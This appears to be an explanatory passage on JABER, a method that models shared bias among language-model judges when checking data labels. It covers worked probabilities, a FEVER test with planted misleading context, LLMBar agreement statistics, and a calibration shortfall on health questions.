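| Label | Bias | Probability at the start (%) | Chance that a judge supports the label (%) | Probability after five supports (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | inactive | 42 | 73 | 34 |
| Correct | active | 18 | 95 | 56 |
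| Wrong | inactive | 28 | 27 | 0 |
| Wrong | active | 12 | 73 | 10 |

A method that treats the five judges as independent evidence would give the label a 99.6 percent chance of being correct, while JABER gives it 90 percent. The chance of support is the same for a correct label without bias as for a wrong label with bias, so further questions of the same kind can never distinguish the two cases. If the label is wrong and the bias is active, JABER's probability that the label is correct settles near 78 percent as judgments accumulate, while the independent method's probability approaches 100 percent. Yang and colleagues prove both results in general. They also show that a fresh label can distinguish the two cases, provided the bias has a different effect, relative to reliability, on fresh labels than on yes-or-no checks.

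The system was tested on FEVER, a dataset of factual claims that people had checked against Wikipedia. It needed human labels for only 56 claims, 16 to set the parameters and 40 for the test. Eight of the 40 started with a wrong label. All the judges were language models. Two Qwen models received a background text that could be misleading, while the arbitrator, a DeepSeek model, looked up its own evidence without that text.

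One false claim concerned the publication date of *The Hobbit*. Both Qwen models accepted it because the background text gave the wrong day. The system's estimated probability that this verdict was correct reached 76 percent, but its estimated probability of a shared bias had also risen by then, and it sent the claim to the arbitrator, which judged it correctly.

JABER made no errors on the 40 claims, and the method that treats judgments as independent made one, which is too small a difference to separate them. A more informative comparison is with a plain rule that got one fresh label for each claim and called the arbitrator only if that label disagreed with the original. The rule also made no errors, but it cost 44 percent more than JABER. In this test, JABER saved money but did not catch any error that a review of the disagreements would have missed. The researchers had also planted the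 bias themselves, whereas an evaluator with a real panel would have to guess which biases to include.

Yang and colleagues' other data show that the underlying problem is real. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, which tests language-model judges against human preferences, follow-up judgments supported correct first choices 68.8 percent of the time and wrong ones 68.5 percent. Agreement therefore gave almost no information about which choices were right, and paying for more follow-up judgments only added cost.

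The system also depends on good estimates of how reliable its judges are, and those come from human labels. On a set of health questions with conflicting reference passages, the calibration labels gave an estimate of 72.7 percent for the accuracy of a fresh label, but its accuracy on the test questions was 80 percent. Because of that underestimate, the system left every question unresolved. Simply replacing every label would have been better when a fresh label cost no more than three times as much as a check.
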